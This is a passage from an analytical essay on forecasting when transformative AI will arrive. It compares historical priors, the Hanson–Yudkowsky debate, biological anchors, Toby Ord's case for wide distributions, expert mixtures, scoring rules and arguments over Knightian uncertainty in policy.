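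The prior is a useful check on current forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and compute-based models now give central estimates in the 2030s. A forecaster needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 21 to move from the 4.6% prior to an even chance by 2036. That seems defensible for a period in which AI went from writing passable paragraphs to doing days of skilled work. Reaching 95% requires a ratio of almost 400, which is much harder to defend because it would not be very surprising for rapid progress to stall short of AGI.

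The prior still matters after the update. With a likelihood ratio of 20, a prior of 1% becomes 17% and a prior of 18% becomes 81%, so Davidson's plausible inputs can still lead to opposite conclusions. The ratio is also a judgement, since nobody can count how often progress like this has led to AGI. A forecaster whose prior already includes the growth in compute would count the same evidence twice by updating on that growth.

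### Hanson's jumps in economic growth

The economist Robin Hanson chose a different reference class, past changes in the growth rate of the world economy. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred model, output grows exponentially in three eras. It doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era and every 909 years in the farming era, and in the industrial era the doubling time is heading towards 6.3 years. Growth in each era was more than a hundred times faster than in the one before.

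If another jump of this size comes, the economy will double about every two weeks. To estimate when, Hanson assumed that each era lasts for a similar number of doublings. His estimates ranged from 1976 to 2120, depending on which era he used for comparison and what he counted. He concluded that a jump was likely within a century. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he suggested that machine intelligence at or above the human level could cause it.

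This shows that a forecast based on history need not be cautious, because an economy that doubles every two weeks is a more extreme prospect than most technologists describe.

The precision of "two weeks" is misleading, however. Hanson also fitted a simpler model, a sum of four exponentials, which puts the next doubling time anywhere from two and a half weeks to four years. He tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting twentieth-century growth. The simpler model predicted a 35-fold increase, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model, which produced the two-week figure, predicted only 22-fold because it put the full arrival of the industrial era at about 2060 instead of 2020.

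The data are also sparse. Hanson had 54 data points for two million years, and only two of them, both population estimates, come from before 10,000 B.C. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a researcher who builds such growth models wrote that, with data this bad, sophisticated mathematics may be no more informative than verbal argument. Despite these problems, history supports a weaker conclusion. As another report from Open Philanthropy argues, growth has sped up a great deal over history, so 120 years of steady growth cannot rule out another increase.

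### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated this with Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008 and in person in 2011. Both expected AI to speed up growth dramatically. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could improve itself until it outgrew the rest of the world, an event the two men called "foom". Hanson expected the whole economy to accelerate together, as it had with farming and industry.

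Hanson had cited psychological research on the "outside view", the practice of predicting from similar past cases and ignoring the details of the present one. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky accepts the research but not Hanson's use of it. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and actually finished one day before. When asked, they said they had finished earlier essays one day before the deadline too. The past was a good guide because the new essay was like the old ones. Yudkowsky argues that AI able to redesign itself differs from farming and industry far more than one essay differs from another.

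*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) adds an argument from economics. In 1976 Robert Lucas pointed out that a statistical pattern can break when the causes behind it change. While the Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation, economists had observed that lower unemployment came with higher inflation. When the Federal Reserve instead tried to push unemployment lower, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation, and the pattern shifted.

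Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which depends on human engineers thinking at human speed. If minds running a million times faster took over the work, they could do all the thinking done between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing in about 21 hours. It would be strange to predict that their next chip would still take 18 months. The same applies to any reference class of human achievements. The rate of 1/170 a year for mathematical conjectures describes human mathematicians, and it is a poor guide now that AI has begun to settle famous problems.

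Yudkowsky's other complaint is that nobody can say which reference class is correct. Hanson compares advanced AI to farming and industry. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares it to Moore's law. A blogger called taw compared it to religious prophecies of a new world, which have never come true. Yudkowsky says that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the emergence of human design, both of which changed how complex things come into existence. Each choice leads to a different forecast, and he calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis". He would rather reason about causes by asking how much an AI gains from using its abilities to improve itself, which models of the feedback loop try to answer.

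Hanson, in *Foom Debate, Again*, answers that he never claimed to have the one true analogy, and that he regards the past jumps as a "useful if weak" prior. Dozens of factors that affect growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but the overall growth rate has risen suddenly and stayed high only three times. He grants that an AI's ability to redesign itself would be a new factor, but says that most new factors do not cause a jump. His evidence also suggests that the gains from each jump spread more evenly than those from the one before, which counts against one project taking over the world. He also distrusts concepts invented for a single unprecedented case, and prefers those that economists have already tested on real growth.

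Reasoning about causes has its own weakness, which Yudkowsky acknowledged in *The Weak Inside View* (2008). He wrote that his view of intelligence let him predict that progress should speed up, but not by how much. When a commenter objected that a prediction without a date cannot be refuted, he replied that he could not make up numbers. Hanson did offer numbers, but he was far from sure of them. When Yudkowsky asked in the same post how surprised Hanson would be if his series of jumps did not continue, Hanson put the chance that it would not at between a quarter and a half. That much doubt makes the two-week figure a poor basis for planning, though the historical pattern still has some value.

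The two men's arguments apply best to different periods. Once AI does the research, the main cause of progress has changed, so Yudkowsky is right that earlier growth rates are a weak guide. Until then, people still do much of the work, as they did in the cases Davidson counts, so history is a better guide to when AGI will arrive than to what follows. Davidson also makes the dispute over reference classes less arbitrary by weighing several against one another and showing how the answer changes, but he doesn't settle it. The classes he used allowed first-trial probabilities from 1/3000 to 1/50, and some critics conclude that no reference class can justify a probability here.

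### Biological anchors

Yudkowsky made a similar objection to the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, taking the human brain as proof that some finite amount is enough. As Epoch AI explains, she considered six "biological anchors", including the compute a brain performs as it matures and the compute of all evolution since the first neurons. She then estimated when better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets would put that much compute within reach. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), called the approach a trick that never works, and began with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had projected strong AI for around 2010.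 He thought that biological quantities are very little help in predicting when engineers will succeed by other means and, separately, that Cotra's dates were too late. Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended her method as useful for setting rough limits. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander credited Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom and the importance of scale, but judged that a central date in the 2050s was no longer plausible.

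## The case for very wide distributions

Recent trends suggest earlier dates than history does. Extrapolating METR's recent trend gives month-long software tasks in 2027, whereas a forecaster who starts from Davidson's prior needs strong evidence just to reach a 50% chance of AGI by 2036. In his March 2026 Forethought essay, Toby Ord argues that most people should have "broad timelines" rather than choosing between short and long ones.

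### Ord's two arguments

Well-informed people disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. AI researchers understand the systems and economists have studied earlier waves of automation, but no one person can judge all the relevant evidence. Ord says that when two equally good experts disagree, each has the better view half the time. He concludes that a narrow range is unreasonable, because it leaves almost no chance that people whose forecasts fall outside it have the better view.

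Ord also argues that many forecasters known for early dates have wide distributions themselves. His main example is Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress. The table shows Kokotajlo's forecast as of March 2026, Ord's own forecast, and the figures Ord gave for Kokotajlo in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July.

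| Forecast | Event | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Milestone not stated | About 4 years away | 9 months to 14 years away |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 3 to 100 years away |

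Ord's event is more demanding than Kokotajlo's, so the eight years between their March medians overstate how much they disagree.

Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's March distribution, which peaks in 2028, to a policymaker, who replies that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". Ord thinks this is a better summary than "four years", although he admits that it undersells the forecast. His own wide distribution still makes some years much more likely than others. It puts 40% of the probability on the nine years from 2029 to 2038, or more than 4% a year, and another 40% on the following 88 years, or less than half a percent a year. An average year in the first period is therefore about ten times as likely as one in the second.

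Other forecasts are similarly wide. Epoch AI collected the leading estimates in 2023, and Ord notes that every one had an 80% interval of at least 50 years. Those forecasts predate the progress of the last three years, though.

In the interview, the host Rob Wiblin raised a better objection. He worried about relying on the long tails of people like Kokotajlo, who have spent far more time modelling fast progress than slow progress. Their late dates might mean little more than "it could take much longer and we don't know". The upper end of Kokotajlo's interval fell from after 2050 to about 2040 in roughly four months, which supports Wiblin's objection because it suggests that the earlier date had no very firm basis. Ord was quoting from memory, so his figures may not match Kokotajlo's exactly. In April, the AI Futures Project had already brought forward Kokotajlo's median for the top-expert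 milestone by about a year and a half.

A forecast with a roughly estimated tail is still better than one with no tail. If the people who have thought hardest about early arrival put a tenth of their probability on dates after 2040, a forecaster who knows less needs a good reason to put less there. Their forecasts are much weaker evidence for how much probability to put on a specific later period, such as the 2080s.

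### Mistakes that make ranges too narrow

Ord described 14 common mistakes in the same interview. Two of them are quoting a single year without its error range and dismissing experts who disagree. Several others cause forecasters to make the range too narrow.

Many people extrapolate a trend without knowing what threshold it must reach. Ord says people used to put AGI at a working day on METR's chart, and then at a working week. If the trend holds, this uncertainty matters less than it seems to, because at 131 days per doubling, a threshold a thousand times higher delays the date by only about three and a half years. To get a range of many decades, a forecaster must also doubt that the trend will last or that it measures the right ability.

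Ord used to think that perhaps one more benchmark remained, and now wonders whether there could be ten. AI learned to read handwritten digits, then to recognise objects in photographs, and later to solve competition mathematics, and each time researchers found that there was more to do. He also expects growth in computing power to slow around 2030. Some of the recent growth came from companies spending much more, and some from the chipmaker TSMC giving AI chips a larger share of its production. That share cannot exceed 100%, and building new factories takes years.

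Another mistake is to forecast when AI companies *could* build transformative AI and present the result as a forecast of when they *will*. Governments might agree to stop, for example, and Ord thinks that decisions of this kind alone give at least a 10% chance that AGI does not arrive by 2040. He also complains that a "could" forecast is almost impossible to refute, because the forecaster can always say that the companies would have succeeded if nobody had interfered. Wiblin defended "could" forecasts, arguing that they give the date by which society must be ready to decide whether to go ahead. Both questions are sensible, but the "will" distribution has a longer tail, so readers need to know which question a forecaster has answered.

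Ord also warns against using the same word for different events, but his own target is open to this criticism. His examples of transformative AI are mass unemployability, faster technological progress and the ability to take over from humanity. A commenter on the Forethought essay found it plausible that the third would come years after the other two, and would have given each its own distribution. Another commenter replied that the gap would be short, because once AI had put half of humanity out of work and doubled the pace of technology, large numbers of AIs would probably be doing AI research too, and vastly more capable systems would soon follow. Some of the width in Ord's forecast may therefore come from a vague target, and how much depends on how fast AI improves between these milestones. But even a gap of years would explain only a small part of Ord's interval, which covers almost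 a century.

### Mixing several experts' forecasts

Ord's argument from disagreement suggests a practical method, which is to average the experts' probabilities:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + w₃F₃(t)

Here F₁(t) is the first expert's probability that AI has arrived by date t, w₁ is the weight given to that expert, and the weights add up to one. Statisticians call the result a mixture. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each published a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Ord says you could do "a lot worse" than mix those three. Their medians differed greatly, but the distributions overlapped a lot. Since then, Kokotajlo's has moved later and Erdil's earlier.

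Averaging experts' probabilities gives a different result from averaging their dates. Suppose one expert is sure that transformative AI will arrive between 2028 and 2030, and another is sure that it will arrive between 2045 and 2050. The average of their central dates is 2038, which both consider almost impossible. A mixture with equal weights instead puts about half of the probability on each range and almost none on the years between.

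The next table shows three imaginary experts with more typical distributions, and two ways of mixing them.

| Arrival | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Equal weights | Weights of 60%, 30% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 56% | 25% | 9% | 30% | 42% |
| 5 to 15 years | 24% | 36% | 21% | 27% | 27% |
| 15 to 40 years | 12% | 24% | 42% | 26% | 19% |
| Later | 8% | 15% | 28% | 17% | 12% |

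The last column is for a forecaster who thinks A has much better evidence. Ord's "half the time" applies only to experts who are equally good, so a forecaster with good reason to trust A should give A more weight. This narrows the distribution, but it stays wide. The chance of waiting more than 15 years falls from 43% with equal weights to 31% when A gets most of the weight. It gets close to A's own 20% only if the forecaster is nearly certain that B and C are wrong.

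It is also hard to know who has better evidence. Staff at AI companies have seen unreleased systems and probably know more than outsiders about the coming year. That gives them little advantage in judging whether research will run into some obstacle in 2035, and many of them have money and reputation at stake. A mixture of forecasts with one weight per expert cannot account for this difference between short-term and long-term knowledge, because each expert's weight is the same at every date.

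More data may not settle the matter either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* observes that a person can expect AGI late without expecting slow gains on benchmarks. Erdil and Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague at the AI Futures Project, differ crucially in how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Both could predict next year's scores perfectly and still disagree about AGI by decades. This helps Ord's case because it removes the most obvious way to tell whose view deserves more weight.

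Two problems limit what a mixture of forecasts can show. Experts read one another and often start from the same data, so ten forecasters who all rely on METR's chart count for much less than ten independent opinions. Many have also widened their own ranges because other people disagree with them, and mixing those ranges counts that disagreement twice, so Ord's two arguments overlap somewhat. If Kokotajlo widened his distribution partly out of respect for people like Erdil, its width is not separate evidence for a wide distribution.

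### Allowing for a wrong model

A mixture's 80% interval can never start before the earliest expert's or end after the latest expert's. If all the experts share a mistaken assumption, the mixture contains it too. Forecasters therefore need another way to widen a range, and Ord helped to develop one long before his essay. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined the safety reports for particle colliders, which put the chance of destroying the Earth at almost nothing. They argued that a calculation of this kind gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

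P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where X is the event and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the total is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

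A doubt of one in a thousand hardly matters for more ordinary probabilities, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. It might turn 10% into 10.001%. But nobody should trust a model of AI progress to that degree. Imagine a forecasting model that puts 90% on arrival between 2028 and 2036. The forecaster trusts the model at 70%, and without it would put only 30% on those years. The interval then deserves

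0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

or 72%. The chance of a date outside it has risen from 10% to 28%, and 21 of those 28 points come from cases in which the model is wrong. If better data made the model certain of its interval, the forecaster could still give those years no more than 79%. To have a true 90% interval, the forecaster must add years at one end or both.

A trust of 70% may sound harsh for a careful piece of work. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculations, any of which can fail:

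P(A) = P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculations)

Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory failed because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Calculations also fail more often than people expect. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying.

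An AI forecast can be wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. Task length may be the wrong measure of progress towards AGI, the trend may not be exponential, and the software may contain a mistake, like the one that added two and a half hours to METR's first time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6. A forecaster who is 87% sure of the theory, 85% sure of the model and 95% sure of the calculations should be only 70% sure that all three are right.

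The hardest number to choose is the 30%, the probability that the forecaster would give those years without the model. Ord and colleagues make the same point about colliders, where few people would claim to know the chance of disaster if the safety argument failed. A historical prior like Davidson's is one reasonable source for the forecaster's number. The choice has a moderate effect in the example. Changing the 30% to 10% lowers the final figure from 72% to 66%, and changing it to 60% raises it to 81%.

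Doubts about a model can move a forecast earlier as well as later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* compares Lifland's January 2026 forecasts with the output of the AI Futures Project's model. His median was about a year and a half later than the model's for AI that could replace a company's software engineers, but a year and a half earlier for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median for the second was earlier because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy, both of which could speed up progress. A forecaster who allows for model error by adding probability only to later years ignores the possibility that the model's date is too late.

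The allowance for error can also shrink when several arguments would fail for different reasons, because an error in one doesn't undermine the others. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend adding independent arguments. A trend and a historical prior are fairly independent, so agreement between them would justify a narrower range than either could alone. Two models fitted to the same time horizons would add much less.

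### Whether a range can be too wide

Forecasters can easily widen their ranges, and doing so does not always hurt their calibration. A forecaster could make 80% of her intervals "from now until the end of time" and the rest absurdly narrow, and her 80% intervals would contain the truth about 80% of the time. To prevent this, statisticians use scoring rules that also reward precision. One such rule, the logarithmic score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Her best strategy under this rule is to state her real beliefs.

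Take three forecasters who all think that AI will arrive at some point in the next 100 years.

| Forecaster | Each of the next 20 years | Each of the 80 years after that |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1% | 1% |
| Moderate | 4% (80% in total) | 0.25% |
| Confident | 4.9% (98% in total) | 0.025% |

The moderate forecaster gives the right year four times as much probability as the flat one if AI arrives within 20 years, and a quarter as much if it arrives later. The possible gain and loss are equal, so her expected score is better whenever the real chance of arrival within 20 years is above 50%. Even if she is quite overconfident, giving 80% when the real chance is 60%, her expected score is still better than the flat forecaster's.

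Making a forecast too narrow usually hurts its score more than making it too wide. Compared with the moderate forecaster, the confident forecaster gains only a factor of 1.2 if AI arrives within 20 years but loses a factor of ten if it does not. His expected score is better only if the true chance of arrival within 20 years is above about 92%.

The same method gives a rough comparison of Ord with Kokotajlo, if we pretend that they were forecasting the same event. In July, Kokotajlo gave about a 90% chance of arrival by 2040, while Ord's median of 2038 implies a little over 50%. If we score them only on whether AI arrives by 2040, Kokotajlo has the better expected score if the real chance is above roughly three quarters, and Ord does if it is lower. Ord's forecast can therefore be the better one even if he is wrong about the 2090s, as long as there is more than about a one in four chance that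 AI arrives after 2040.

Transformative AI will arrive only once, so each forecaster will get only one score, which could easily reflect luck. We can use the scoring rule to calculate the penalty for excess width, but not to determine today whether Ord's interval is too wide. The far end of the interval is probably its weakest part. Davidson's prior and the possibility of a treaty both support some probability after 2050, but neither gives much reason to end the interval at 100 years rather than 50. This makes little difference for most decisions, because few plans depend on which endpoint is right.

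### Planning without a date

Ord worries that officials will take "we don't know" as permission to assume whichever date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting within a year, but carries on as usual because experts also think it could credibly not erupt. Waiting for certainty is no better, since the uncertainty will probably last until the events have begun, when only crude responses remain.

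He advises hedging against early arrival, when society would be least prepared, by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments and universities do far too little of this. People who already work on AI safety may err the other way, by betting on early arrival instead of hedging against it.

Ord also wants people to keep taking on long projects, such as founding a research field or training for a new career. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving in the next five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results loses about a fifth of its expected value. If it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the best quick project, it is still clearly the better choice. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

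One commenter on the Forethought essay accepted the wide distribution but still thought most people should concentrate on early arrival, and expected that work to do little harm if AI came late. Another commenter doubted this because AI companies use the same reasoning to justify pushing the technology forward.

How much the discount matters depends on the forecast and the project. Suppose a five-year project would do 1.5 times as much good as a quick one before the discount. On Ord's numbers, the longer project keeps 80% of its value, so it is still 1.2 times as good as the quick one. With a median of four years, like Kokotajlo's in July, it loses more than half of its value and the quick project is better. If the longer project would do ten times as much good before the discount, it would be better in both cases.

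## The case against giving probabilities

Ord's advice about five-year projects depends on his estimate of a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. Nobody has measured that probability or can check it until the event happens or the five years run out. Some critics conclude that governments should not act on such numbers.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. It discusses forecasts of the chance that AI causes human extinction. They do not object to researchers making these forecasts or companies using them, but they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's unexplained 10% does not provide one. A ban on openly released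 AI models, for example, would hurt everyone who expected to benefit from them, in order to prevent a speculative future danger.

### What could justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with past frequencies, a theory or personal judgement.

Insurers set a driver's premium from the accident rates of similar drivers. Their estimate might change by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar, which they can tolerate. People have suggested comparing human extinction with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that kill many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They grant that the difference from car insurance is one of degree.

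Theory makes it possible to estimate the risk from large asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Researchers can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technological progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

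The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people trained in methods that work well for world politics) spent months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave practically zero. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid for successful persuasion. The written explanations contained a lot of speculation and hardly any quantitative models.

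Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record cannot show whose forecasts of very unlikely events to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. If the two answered different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around a hundred million questions for their logarithmic scores to show reliably which was better. Giving both the same questions would reduce this to very roughly a hundred thousand, which is still more than anyone will answer.

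### From extinction to dates

The argument about track records mostly fails for the date of transformative AI, because the probabilities are not tiny. Many forecasters give tens of percent for the next 15 years, and a few hundred questions can show whether someone is well calibrated in that range. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think AI milestones are reasonable to forecast, and that success with earlier milestones is evidence of skill with later ones. But skill at predicting benchmark scores may still not carry over to predicting transformative AI, and Erdil and Lifland disagree about whether it does.

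The objection that forecasters lack a theory applies only partly to forecasts of dates. Narayanan and Kapoor do criticise date forecasts that take the brain's computation as the requirement for AGI, but people who forecast dates also have measured trends. Extrapolating from short tasks to long ones resembles extrapolating from small asteroids to large ones. The asteroid forecast is better because forecasters can use physics to calculate how large an asteroid must be for its impact to be a catastrophe. No theory gives the time horizon at which AI becomes transformative, or a reason for the trend to continue until then.

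Reference classes are also slightly more useful for dates. Davidson's gave estimates from 1% to 18% for the chance of AGI by 2036. The worry about who makes the forecasts also applies to dates, since people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, which probably makes researchers' forecasts too early.

The problem of definition is worse for forecasts of dates than for forecasts of extinction, which is at least easy to recognise. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, more than 1,300 people on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had together given a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), they argue that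 no capability threshold will mark a sudden change in AI's effects, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give nobody a reason to act. This is a good objection to dates for "AGI", but a weaker one to Ord's threshold, which he defines by AI's effects.

Published dates have also been unstable. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, forecast dates moved much earlier after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024. In the second half of 2025 they moved back, to later than they were before those models appeared. New evidence should change forecasts, but such large swings in both directions within about a year suggest that mood also influenced them.

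### Risk and uncertainty

Narayanan and Kapoor's three routes are close to three kinds of probability that the economist Frank Knight described a century earlier in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). The first comes from calculation, as with dice, where anyone can work out the chances without throwing them. The second comes from statistics. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but knows what proportion usually do and treats the loss as a normal cost. The third is an "estimate", such as a manufacturer's opinion on whether a bigger factory will pay. The manufacturer may also have an opinion about how reliable that estimate is, but there are too few similar cases to check it against.

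Knight called measurable cases "risk" and used "uncertainty" only for unmeasurable ones. He used the distinction to explain profit. Businesses can turn risks into predictable costs by pooling them, but someone has to bear uncertainty and may profit from judging it well.

Forecasting transformative AI looks much more like Knight's example of a manufacturer deciding whether to expand a factory than his example of champagne bottles, which burst at a known rate. Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a judgement like the manufacturer's is correct. Yet he also held that nothing is absolutely unique, that the two kinds of case differ only by degree, and that people sensibly rate one another's judgement by how past decisions turned out. His distinction is therefore a reason to distrust a precise date, but it does not show that a forecaster knows nothing.

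Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, adds a useful middle category called "bounded" uncertainty, in which a regulator knows that a probability lies between, say, 10% and 20%, but knows nothing about where in that range it falls. Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, thinks that pure uncertainty, with no bounds, is rare in regulation.

### Several probabilities instead of one

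The theory of imprecise probabilities represents bounded uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion that fits the evidence. The committee as a whole represents one person's belief.

The standard example is an urn with 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing red is one third, while the chance of drawing blue could be anything from zero to two thirds. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and also on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue can justify both choices, because the first requires it to be below one third and the second above. A person who holds a set of probabilities and prefers known odds can make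 both choices consistently.

If a forecaster treats all the possibilities as equally likely, the answer depends on how the forecaster describes them. The philosopher Jake Chandler made this point about quantities such as X and 1/X. Suppose a forecaster knows only that an AI trend doubles every four to 12 months. If all doubling times in that range are equally likely, there is a 25% chance that the trend doubles in under six months. The same information can be expressed as one to three doublings a year, and if all those rates are equally likely, the chance is 50%.

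The three members of a hypothetical committee put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10%, 30% and 60%. A government can buy a programme that prevents a loss of 100 if it arrives by then and does nothing otherwise. The table shows the programme's expected gain or loss under each member's estimate.

| Cost of the programme | At 10% | At 30% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +5 | +25 | +55 |
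| 40 | −30 | −10 | +20 |
| 70 | −60 | −40 | −10 |

All the members would buy the programme at a price of 5 and refuse it at 70, so the government does not need a single probability to decide at either price. At 40 the members disagree, and the theory alone does not determine whether the government should buy it.

The committee can learn by having each member apply Bayes' rule. News that is four times as likely if AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't moves the three opinions to about 31%, 63% and 86%. But a committee with every opinion from 0% to 100% can never learn, because the members at 0% and 100% never move and the others still fill the range between them. No evidence can therefore change the position of a policymaker who says that anything could happen. To use a range, she must rule out some probabilities and then defend the endpoints, much as a forecaster defends a single estimate.

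### What the replies achieve

Defenders of probabilities say that "unpredictable" is itself a claim that needs an argument. Meteorologists have one for the weather, because they can show that small errors in today's measurements grow until they ruin any forecast for a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. Nobody has shown a similar limit for AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor do give an argument, which they call empirical and say future evidence could in theory overturn, so this reply works only against people who simply assert that the future is unknowable. It also works better for dates than for extinction, because the sceptics forecast dates too. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Kapoor and Narayanan wrote with colleagues including Kokotajlo and Lifland, forecasts that existing benchmarks will saturate by 2028 and that AI short of "strong AGI"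 will keep failing at some routine tasks through at least 2029.

Another reply is that refusing to give a number does not make AI safe or distant. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* contrasts modern aviation, where several things must go wrong to cause a crash, with a new computer program, where any one of many bugs can cause a failure. If a company's security engineers don't understand its system, that is no reason to think it is secure. A commenter objected that knowing which case AI resembles requires a model of AI, and that people dispute which model is right. I think the commenter is right, but the objection weakens the case for reassurance as much as the case for alarm. Uncertainty about dates isn't reassuring either, because surprises can make AI arrive sooner as well as later.

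Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high. Testing a policy only at the bottom of the range amounts to using a low point estimate. They argue that people who want to restrict freedom must justify the estimates behind the restriction. That is a reasonable argument against banning AI development, but it gives a government no reason to forgo cheap preparations that restrict nobody.

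A third reply is that words are less precise than numbers. Scott Alexander points out in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten) that "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and that people would act differently on the two. Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). They recommend policies for "a range of possible estimates", and she asks which range they mean. She also shows that a changing number can be informative. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. News reports over the same weeks conflicted on whether Russia would invade.

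A policymaker who accepts ranges can agree with all of this, because "10% to 60%" is also clearer than "possible". Alexander also argues that even a lightly held opinion is best given as a single probability. In his view, a 50% chance describes the balance between outcomes and isn't meant to show how much the speaker knows. But a government often has to decide whether to wait for more evidence, and that decision depends on how much the forecaster already knows. By Laplace's rule, one head moves the estimate for an untested coin from 50% to 67%, but if the coin has already landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, another head moves it only to 50.5%. Alexander would say that anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind an estimate can ask. That works in conversation, but by the time someone thinks to ask about a lone percentage in a government briefing, the forecaster is usually no longer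 there to answer.

The strongest reply is that every decision implies some weighting of the outcomes. The economist Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, and that this does not make the probabilities well founded. A single choice also reveals only a limit on the probability, not an exact value. For example, a government that refuses the programme at 40 acts as if the chance of AI by 2036 were below 40%. So this reply does not force the policymaker to give up her range.

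It does show that she cannot use the range to avoid a decision. Knight conceded that the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to conduct in a single isolated case. At a price of 40, she must either buy the programme or not, and either choice favours some members of the committee over others.

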